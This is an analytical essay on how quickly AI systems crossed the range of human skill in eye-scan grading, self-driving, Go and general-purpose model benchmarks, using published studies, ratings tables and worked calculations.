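Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that a grader passes. Fourteen specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The 1996 program scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than they did but raised over three times as many false alarms. A 2007 program did worse than that on both measures (86% and 77%), though on different images. Google's 2016 program reached 97.5% and 93.4%, about level with the eight specialists in its test.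 AI didn't improve steadily over these twenty years, so the average rate of improvement doesn't show how fast it progressed at any point.

In 2016 one program matched specialists at detecting retinopathy on its developers' test, but that didn't mean clinics could buy one that would do the same on their patients. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven retinopathy programs on 311,604 images from US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and most programs did no better than human graders.

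### Driving since 2017

In 2017, Alexander had the impression that progress on self-driving cars had stalled when they had fewer preventable accidents than a drunk or untrained driver but more than a competent adult. He thought they already had better reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals running into the road.

Driverless cars have since passed the average driver in some places. The best independent evidence is about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used federal reports for driverless crashes and state police records for human ones. Companies have to report scrapes that ordinary drivers never mention to the police, so the researchers judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of 736 incidents met that standard, according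 to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

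Waymo's own researchers find larger differences, though they count crashes with injuries. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, and no type was significantly more common. For the 271 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Even 271 million miles is too few to give a separate figure for fatal crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

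Robotaxi crashes injure people less often partly because the cars are often empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all US driverless operators, found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones. The share was 44% for driverless crashes with passengers on board, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This affects how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash, so it doesn't weaken the 68% reduction found by the IIHS. However, the IIHS comparison is limited because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

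The human benchmark in these studies is total crashes divided by total miles, including those of drivers who are drunk or half asleep. If such drivers covered a tenth of the miles and caused half the crashes, everyone else would crash 44% less often than the average. A self-driving car that crashes 68% less often than the average would still beat those sober, alert drivers, but one that crashes 35% less often, as in San Francisco, would not. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance comparison that used a tougher benchmark of newer human-driven cars with modern safety features, though it did not select for better drivers. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

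Nobody has measured how Waymo compares with the best drivers, and doing so would be hard. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, an average person who drives 12,000 miles a year has a crash about every 20 years. Roughly 9% of such people would drive for 50 years without a crash through luck alone, so a clean record is weak evidence that someone is a top driver. The data show at most that, on city streets in a few mostly warm places, self-driving cars went from worse than a competent adult to better than the average driver within about seven years of Alexander's post. They provide little evidence about driving on ice, the example he gave.

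### Can these cases predict the next one?

None of these crossings took less than a year, although the tasks range from board games to medical images. Go took over 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Including Go, we have start and end dates for six tasks. If something has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen in the next one as 1/(n + 2). For six tasks, that gives a one-in-eight chance that the next crossing will take less than a year.

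The rule assumes that trials are independent, but the six tasks are related. Three of them are board games, and Grace concedes that board games have enough in common that they could all be exceptions. If the six tasks count as only three independent trials, the estimate rises to one in five.

The choice of tasks could bias the times in either direction. Board games have ratings and long records, which makes a slow climb easy to document. Grace mentions faster crossings in arithmetic, easy board games and narrow perceptual tasks. But a list of completed crossings leaves out the tasks AI still struggles with. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that, in 20 years, robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. Its overview also includes the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where AI took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to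 beating the best player in 2011. AI Impacts guesses that the full climb from beginner would have taken at least a decade.

The small research communities and slow hardware growth of the past are better reasons to expect AI to go from beginner to champion faster next time. One man wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, and chess programmers had to wait for chips to improve. If clock speed had grown twice as fast after 1984, and each doubling was worth 60 rating points, chess programs would have gained the 1,200 points in about 15 years instead of 21. The saving is modest because much of the gain came from other improvements, which this calculation leaves at their old pace.

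These times are a poor base rate, mainly because one new method can complete several crossings within a few years. Deep neural networks, which learn from examples through many layers of simple calculations, matched trained people on ImageNet in 2015, eye specialists in 2016 and a StarCraft professional in 2018. Those crossings had started in 2012, 1996 and 1998, so their lengths of 3, 20 and 20 years depend heavily on how long before the method's arrival each one began. In 2011, a forecaster extrapolating from earlier progress on eye scans would have had little reason to expect AI to match specialists within five years.

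Grace argued in 2015 that if narrow systems usually cross the human range slowly, a general system should also take some time to get from the least skilled paid work to AI research. She reasoned that combining many skills that each improve gradually, at different times, wouldn't make overall progress much faster. She also saw no clear reason why a general method should improve faster than a narrow one.

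Grace raised two objections to her own comparison. Progress in chess and Go may have depended mostly on hardware, while general AI might depend more on better algorithms or more data. The methods people use to think may also gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Differences in human brain size allow a rough estimate of that gain. The SD of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about 7 SD on a logarithmic scale. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so a doubling would add roughly 2 SD of intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points at chess. At that rate, going from 1300 to 2800 Elo would take five doublings, compared with 25 to 50 for a chess program that gained only from hardware. Grace calls each of these correlations problematic, and a correlation among people whose brains differ in size by about 10% can't establish what doubling a brain would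 do.

A further objection is that general systems improve at many tasks at once. Suppose AI takes 20 years to go from beginner to champion at each of ten skills, and separate teams start on them at intervals over 30 years. Average performance across the ten then takes 50 years to reach champion level. A single system that improves at all ten together takes 20 years, because it avoids the staggered starts. Each skill still takes 20 years, though, unless the general system also improves faster than the narrow programs did. It might, because an advance that helps with every task is worth much more to its developer than a better draughts program, and so attracts more money and researchers.

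## Was Go crossed in thirty years or in six months?

Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to the level of the world's best player, but only about five months to get from beating a professional to beating a winner of 18 international titles. AI Impacts starts the longer period some time before 1987, because programs already played better than human beginners by then, and ends it in 2017. The shorter period runs from October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, to March 2016, when a later version beat Lee Sedol.

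In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateur ranks start at 30 kyu for a complete beginner, advance to 1 kyu, and then continue from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale of nine dan grades. A stronger player can give a weaker one a handicap of free stones on the board at the start. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank is worth roughly one stone.

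### From the first program to strong amateur play

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. How well it played is unknown, so AI Impacts bases its date for beginner level on informed guesses from the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki. The guesses are plausible, since a 1983 article put the best programs at about 20 kyu, which is still naive novice level but some way above a beginner's 30 kyu. Programs then improved very little for two decades. In 1998, very strong players could beat a program even after giving it a handicap of 25 to 30 stones. In 2003, programs on one internet server were still between 20 and 15 kyu, though other accounts put the best programs of that time at an intermediate level.

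The methods that worked for chess failed at Go because Go has far more possible moves and its positions are harder to score. Looking four moves ahead from a typical chess position means examining about 1.5 million sequences, but from an empty Go board it means almost 17 billion. A chess program can get a fair estimate of the positions at the end of a search by counting pieces. In Go, the value of a group of stones depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it, which may not become clear until much later. Programmers tried to write down what human experts know about such positions, but the resulting programs gained almost nothing from faster computers.

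In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, introduced Monte Carlo tree search, a method that scores positions without any expert knowledge. To score a position, the program plays many games from it to the end with random or nearly random moves and records who wins. If Black wins 620 of 1,000 such games after one move and 480 of 1,000 after another, the moves score 0.62 and 0.48. The program then plays more of its simulated games from the moves that have scored well so far, and from the best replies to them, so it searches those moves most deeply. Random play is a poor imitation of real Go, but the search corrected for this well enough. Faster computers could play more simulated games, so Go programs at last benefited from better hardware.

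By 2009 programs using this method held low dan ranks on the Go server KGS, and in 2011 a program called Zen reached 5 dan there. If the 2003 ranks are right, programs climbed around 20 ranks in eight years, after climbing at most five in the previous twenty. The thirty-year average therefore hides a long period with almost no progress, followed by a fast climb through most of the amateur range. These are some of the best-known results from then on:

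| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu, 5-dan professional | 7 stones | Program won |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan professional | 4 stones | Program won |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan professional | 4 stones | Program won |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Franz-Jozef Dickhut, 6-dan amateur | None | Dickhut won the series |
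| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional | None | Program won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional | None | Program won 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | None | Program won 3–0 |

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. According to a University of Alberta timeline, Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and researchers at DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh independently showed that a neural network could learn to predict expert players' moves. DeepMind's network became AlphaGo's policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position so that the search can concentrate on a handful of moves instead of hundreds.

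The policy network first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs. DeepMind then had it play against itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* report that the improved network won 80% of its games against the original and played at about amateur 3 dan without any search. DeepMind used 30 million more games of self-play to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. This lets the search stop after a few moves and score the position directly, although the 2015 version of AlphaGo still combined that estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

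During a game, the program builds up a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average score of the positions that followed the move in earlier simulations, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. Move A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.55 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.62. Move B has P = 0.05, Q = 0.50 and only 2 visits, so its total is 0.50 + 0.05 × 10/3, or about 0.67. The next simulation goes to B, even though the policy network thought little of it and it has scored slightly worse so far. If B keeps scoring worse, its total soon falls below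 A's. When time runs out, the program plays the move it visited most.

### What self-play changed

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that gives both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. It began with random settings and knew only the rules. In each position of a self-play game, the search used the network to choose a move, and it usually chose a better one than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then adjusted the network to make this quantity smaller:

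(z − v)² − π·log p + a small penalty on large network weights

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), so the first term penalises wrong predictions. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match the search's probabilities, π. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60%, training pushes the network towards 60%. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy, and so on. In the finished program, the network was rated 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with the search, which shows how much better the search's moves were than the network's own.

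After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version in all 100 games they played. By this measure, it went from beginner to champion in less than a day and a half. Like the 44 days of AlphaStar's training, this figure leaves out the years researchers spent finding a method that worked.

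It also understates the computing involved. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 12 years of play, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once.

AlphaGo Zero is also a test of the idea that AI slows down around human level because it learns by imitating people. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what a professional would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught program's rating rose smoothly throughout training, with no reported stall at human level.

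Imitation therefore held a program back only when it was the program's only training. AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, began by learning from human games and then improved through self-play. It finished far above the version that beat Lee and only 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero, which had learned nothing from people. Starting with human games did little lasting harm to a program that could then learn from winning and losing. Learning this way is unusually easy in Go, because the rules determine who won and playing more games takes only computing time.

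### Dating superhuman play

Silver and colleagues rated the four versions of AlphaGo in a tournament between programs, with five seconds per move. TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks, and GPUs are the graphics chips that most researchers used.

| Version | Main opponent | Hardware while playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
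| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo gained 595 Elo points in the five months between its matches with Fan and Lee. But the win over Lee is weak evidence that it was already better than every human, because a program of exactly Lee's strength would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. AI Impacts doesn't treat the 3–0 win over Ke Jie as proof either, just as it didn't accept Deep Blue's match as the end of the chess crossing. It relies instead on a 100-game match that AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master.

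The Elo formula turns that score into a rating gap. If the expected score is 0.89, the gap d satisfies

0.89 = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so 10^(d/400) is 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1. The logarithm of 8.1 is 0.908, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of about 363 points. A hundred games is a small sample, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 260 to 470. The tournament gave a similar figure of 327.

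AlphaGo Zero would be stronger than Ke Jie, then, as long as Master was no more than 363 points weaker than him. A player 363 points weaker wins about 11% of the time, so Master would only need to beat Ke Jie more often than that. It had just won three games out of three against him, which a program with an 11% chance in each game would do about once in 750 attempts. For this reason, AI Impacts takes 2017 as a reasonable date for play at the level of the best human. Master's 60 online games against leading professionals, which ended in January 2017, support the same year. It won all of them, although nearly all were fast games that gave the humans little time to think.

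If we end the short crossing with Ke Jie's defeat instead of Lee's, it lasted 19 months, from October 2015 to May 2017. That is still very short compared with the thirty years before it.

The argument assumes that Elo gaps add up, so that a program much stronger than Master must also do better against the people Master beats. This is not always true. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They won more than 97% of their games against it. By the Elo formula that would make them at least 600 points stronger, but they won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the trick and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. A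 rating earned in ordinary games can therefore overstate how well a program has mastered Go.

### How much of the jump came from computing power?

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the match with Lee began, Brundage wrote that he thought AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was impressive, but that people should be somewhat less surprised by it after accounting for the hardware, data and staff behind it.

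Part of his evidence was a test in DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper, which measured the program's rating on different amounts of hardware with two seconds per move. The last column below gives the average rating gain per doubling of the number of GPUs since the previous row.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
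| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 56 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 42 |

Hardware alone raised the rating by 987 points, which Brundage described as the difference between amateur and professional skill. He suggested that human skill may therefore span a fairly small part of the possible range, as Yudkowsky's drawing implies. He thought that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, better computers might have taken the same program from amateur to superhuman in one step.

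However, the human band looks narrow in this test mainly because of one unusual step, the addition of a second GPU, which produced more than half of those 987 points. With one GPU, the rest of the machine was probably waiting for the neural networks. From two GPUs upwards, each doubling added about 60 points on average, the top of the 30 to 60 point range that Grace gives for chess programs. At that rate, a gain of 987 points would take more than 16 doublings, or nearly 100,000 times as many GPUs.

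The same step makes it hard to say how much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs was due to hardware. On a chart from DeepMind (2017), Crazy Stone has a rating of about 1,900, so the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was about 1,240 points stronger. Crazy Stone used no GPUs and slightly fewer than 48 CPUs. Extra hardware explains about three-quarters of the gap if we compare Crazy Stone with AlphaGo on one GPU, but only about a third if we use AlphaGo on two GPUs. Neither split is exact, because AlphaGo needed its networks to make use of the GPUs.

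Brundage emphasised the one-GPU version, which he thought was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no better than the newest version of Zen. The ratings show a larger gap, with this version about 280 points above Crazy Stone. DeepMind's standard single-machine version used eight GPUs. Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that it won 499 of 500 games against the other leading programs, and beat them even after giving them four free moves, a four-stone handicap. Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten top professionals with the same handicap in 2012 and 2013. So even on one machine, AlphaGo's lead over its rivals was about as large as the professionals' lead over those rivals had been.

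Earlier research had also found that hardware accounted for at least half of progress in Go and similar fields. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* quotes a 2013 review of six areas of computing, including chess and Go, in which better algorithms brought gains 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. By that estimate, hardware contributed between half and two-thirds of the total. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) studied records from five areas, including both games, and concluded that progress depended on exponential growth in computing power.

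After Brundage wrote, AlphaGo kept improving while needing less hardware to play. AlphaGo Master used 4 TPUs where AlphaGo Lee had used 48, and was 1,119 points stronger. Much of this progress came from better network design. When Silver and colleagues compared the designs directly, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. Training still required a great deal of computing, so a hobbyist with a good idea could not have made this progress at home.

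### Fifteen to twenty people in place of two

Brundage puts the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, while the Facebook team that built a rival program, darkforest, had one or two. AlphaGo also used much more hardware. Brundage couldn't find any earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs, though the largest version of darkforest had 64 GPUs. At one event in November 2014, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. Less than a year later, AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs to play Fan Hui.

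AlphaGo's staff were also unusually well suited to the job. David Silver and Aja Huang had substantial experience with Go and with programming computers to play it, and Brundage thinks this shaped both the networks and how DeepMind trained them. He contrasts this with DeepMind applying its existing program for Atari video games to Go and getting the same result, which would have been much stronger evidence of a general advance in AI. Instead, a company had put many of the best people in a field to work on one problem, so progress on that problem was to be expected.

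It is harder to say how long Go programs would have taken without DeepMind. Other teams' programs were already improving quickly with the same kind of neural network. Facebook's program gained two to three dan ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range there in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. Both were still well short of a top professional. Brundage guesses that AlphaGo's victory came perhaps a few years early, and even that is relative to the pace of small teams with small computers.

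Go therefore shows that a large increase in effort can bring several years of progress within about two years in a field where very few people had worked before, but not that the effort would have worked at any time. Brundage thinks the same algorithms probably could not have produced a superhuman player ten or twenty years earlier, because computers were too slow. Monte Carlo tree search had existed for less than a decade when the project began, and networks that could predict expert moves were brand new. DeepMind invested when the main ingredients were ready and few people were combining them. We can't infer from Go whether AI research as a whole has been neglected in the same way.

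### What forecasters expected

After the win over Fan Hui, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had not expected such a win for another decade or more. Coulom, who knew computer Go well, had said something similar in *Wired*. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind the claim, and he found several people who had expected faster progress. In early 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. At about the same time, a gathering of experts on AI for games generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

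The most accurate forecast Brundage cites came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. That was one year too early if the win over Lee counts. Extrapolating from handicaps gives a similar date. Strong players could give programs at least 25 stones in 1998, while Zen needed only four against a top professional in 2012. At that pace, about 1.5 stones a year, the last four would have gone by about 2015. This calculation is crude because a stone doesn't represent the same difference in skill at every level and a few games can't establish a program's strength.

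Extrapolating the trend was unreliable because it had since slowed. Crazy Stone reached 5 dan on KGS in January 2012 and only 6 dan by March 2014. A forecaster who updated Yamashita's calculation in 2014 would probably have predicted a later date, just before neural networks brought rapid progress. The slowdown was a poor guide to what would happen once a large company joined in.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a later survey of AI researchers, reports a median forecast of 17.6 years, or about 2034, for a program that could defeat the best Go players "training only on as many games as the best Go ...". Without that limit on training, the forecast would look badly wrong, because AlphaGo had already beaten Lee when the researchers answered in May and June 2016. They had read in the survey that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life,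 and AlphaGo a hundred million against itself.

The 42 people who answered were estimating when a program would learn as efficiently as a person, so it is a mistake to present their answers as a forecast of when AI would win at Go. AlphaGo Zero did not learn that efficiently in 2017 either, because even its three-day run used nearly 100 times as many games as Lee had played.

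## How fast have general-purpose models climbed the human range since 2022?

On technical and scientific tests, general-purpose AI models rose from the level of an average person to that of a trained specialist in a little over two years. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that put people and AI models on one scale, dates the average level to late 2022 and the specialist level to 2025. It projects that models will reach the level of top performers in October 2027. These models answer chemistry exams, write software and solve competition mathematics, so their record bears more directly on how quickly AI in general gets from average to expert than the record of programs that played only chess or Go.

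### Putting people on a scale built for AI

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common. The lab built on the Rosetta Stone framework, a method closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gets round this problem. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores under

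expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 2, a model one point above the difficulty should score 88%. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two that never took the same one.

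The lab then added groups of people as if they were models, using human scores that other researchers had published. It started with 38 benchmarks and removed eight that are easy for people but hard for AI.

| Group | Example of who took the tests | Capability | When models reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Online crowd workers | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | PhDs and PhD students outside their own field | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
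| Domain expert | PhDs and PhD students in their own field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Teams of mathematicians | 2.97 | Not yet, when the lab published |
| Top performer | A three-time olympiad gold medallist | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The 95% interval for the last date runs from May 2027 to March 2028. On this scale, domain experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in March 2025. They are 1.99 points above average humans and 1.99 points below top performers. If the projection holds, models will take about two and a half years to go from domain expert to top performer, slightly longer than they took to go from average human to domain expert.

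The lab made its projection when GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the strongest model in its data. The research organisation Epoch AI has more recent scores on its own index, which uses a different unit. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 on Epoch's index and about 1.54 on the lab's scale, while GPT-5 scores 150 and about 2.81, so one point on the lab's scale equals roughly 18.5 on Epoch's. That would put top performers at about 182 on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that pace, models would cover the remaining 19 points or so by the autumn of 2027. Progress has therefore kept up with the projection, although this doesn't test whether the lab placed people correctly on its scale.

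### How much rests on a handful of human scores?

Most of the human groups have only two to four scores each. The top performers have two, both 90%, from a leading player on GeoBench and the olympiad medallist on MATH, a set of competition problems. Small changes in such high scores have a large effect. If a is 2, raising both scores from 90% to 95% would raise the group by about 0.37 points, which is nearly half a year of progress at the projected rate.

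The date when a model reaches expert level also depends on which experts it is compared with. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists scored 81.2% in the test's original paper, while PhDs whom OpenAI later recruited scored 69.7%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored between the two groups, at 77.3%, in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The skilled generalists scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

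The method failed when the lab put the eight excluded benchmarks back, ranking average humans above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Crowd workers have mostly taken common-sense tests, on which people do well and AI has historically done badly. Because the method estimates a test's difficulty from AI performance, it rates these tests as hard and the crowd workers as highly capable. Skilled generalists have mostly taken hard science tests, so their scores aren't inflated in the same way. When the lab filled some gaps with estimated scores, most expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human's score was still too high.

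### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the researchers replaced the single scale with four skills. Each test-taker, human or AI, has a separate ability in each skill (A₁ to A₄), and each benchmark has a weight for how much each skill counts (w₁ to w₄). The expected score becomes

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − d)))

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from pure guessing. Because the formula adds the skills together, a test-taker who is weak in one can make up for it with another. The calculation finds the skills from patterns in the scores, and the researchers named them by looking at which benchmarks depended most on each.

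| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | – |
| Agentic work (carrying out long tasks) | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Just reaching skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average humans, below experts | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
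| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since no recent model has taken the main ones | – |

The science result is less impressive than it looks, because the tests reward recall across a whole field and a chemist with a PhD has studied only part of chemistry. Every model on that scale since 2023 is above the human groups, including models that could not have done a chemist's job. On one set of chemistry questions, the specialists scored 43% and the best model 81%. We can't measure how long models took to cross the human range on this skill, because they were already past the experts when the record starts.

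Only 6% of the pairings of test-takers and benchmarks have scores, so the calculation didn't produce a single answer until the researchers added two assumptions. The first is that each new model in a family tends to improve on the one before. The second is that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and that a committee is at least as good as any of its members. In this version, the researchers therefore assumed the order of the human groups, but the size of the gaps between them still depends on the data.

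Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a different solution from the other six. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The minority solution puts people much lower on agentic work and somewhat higher on abstract puzzles, where models would still be below the average human. The science result barely changes. We can't tell from the available data which solution is right, so on agentic work models could be just reaching the level of skilled generalists or about to overtake every human group.

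The researchers also moved some people and scores between groups. The olympiad medallist was a top performer in the first version and a domain expert in the second. An estimated score of 89.8% on MMLU, a broad exam, represented domain experts in the first version and the best high-school students in the second. Neither change is unreasonable, but both show that the group names describe people only loosely.

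The finding that experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles may have gone out of date within days. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Every leading model had scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test earlier that year. R&D World reports that Astra, helped by OpenAI software that managed its memory of the game, needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels it completed. Beating the median tester doesn't show that Astra would beat experts. ARC-AGI-3 is also not one of the benchmarks that defined the puzzle skill, though it comes from the same family.

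### Rating the questions instead

Another approach is to rate how demanding each question is, which avoids most of the problems with human samples. Researchers had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 abilities, at levels from 0 upwards, and checked some of its ratings against human ratings. For most fields of knowledge, level 3 is high-school material and level 5 is graduate material. A model's score is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores, whereas on Epoch's index it can.

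To compare models with people, the researchers used 183 questions from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, language models reached the level of a student in about the top fifth on every ability where a comparison was possible. By 2024 or 2025, they could answer most questions that require graduate-level knowledge. Models therefore took one or two years to go from the level of a good school student to that of a graduate.

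Nearly all the abilities improved in a straight line, with no sign of a plateau. At least from one model to the next, this is evidence against the idea that models slow down around the ordinary human level because they learn from ordinary people's writing. But the study covered only text and only 21 models, none of them from Anthropic's Claude family. It also had no questions rated above level 5, so it can't show where experts or top performers fall, and scores above that level are extrapolations.

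### Contests where people have rankings

Programming and mathematics contests give a firmer answer, because thousands of people enter and the organisers rank everyone. Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, gives competitors ratings much like chess ratings. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimated where the company's models would have placed.

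| Model | Rating | Percentile among Codeforces competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview that September, and published the o3 result in February 2025. Its models therefore went from the 11th percentile to the 99.8th in nine months, and from just above the median competitor to the 99.8th in five. They gained 1,916 rating points over those nine months, while chess programs took 49 years to gain about 2,100.

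Programming contestants are far better programmers than the median adult, so this climb starts at a high level. The early o3 would have ranked among the best 200 active competitors, but the very best humans, who solved more than 85% of the problems they faced, were still much stronger.

The simulated contests were fairly close to real ones. OpenAI used problems from after the models' training data ended and allowed ten submissions per problem. To offset o3's speed, it gave the model the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. The comparison still favored o3, which produced 1,162 solutions per problem, far more than a person could write during a contest, and used a learned scoring method to choose which to submit. The rating therefore reflects o3 running with a lot of computing power. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 solutions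 were correct, yet o3's first submission was one of them.

The nine-month figure also covers only OpenAI's general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's contest-programming system AlphaCode 2 had already reached the 85th percentile by generating up to a million candidate solutions per problem. Counting specialised systems would make the crossing longer, because AI as a whole had passed the median competitor before GPT-4o existed.

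At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, a version of o1 trained for the event competed under the same rules as the contestants and placed at the 49th percentile. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which scored 396 points, where about 360 were needed for a gold medal. Relative to these students, AI rose from the median to gold-medal level in about five months, between September 2024 and February 2025.

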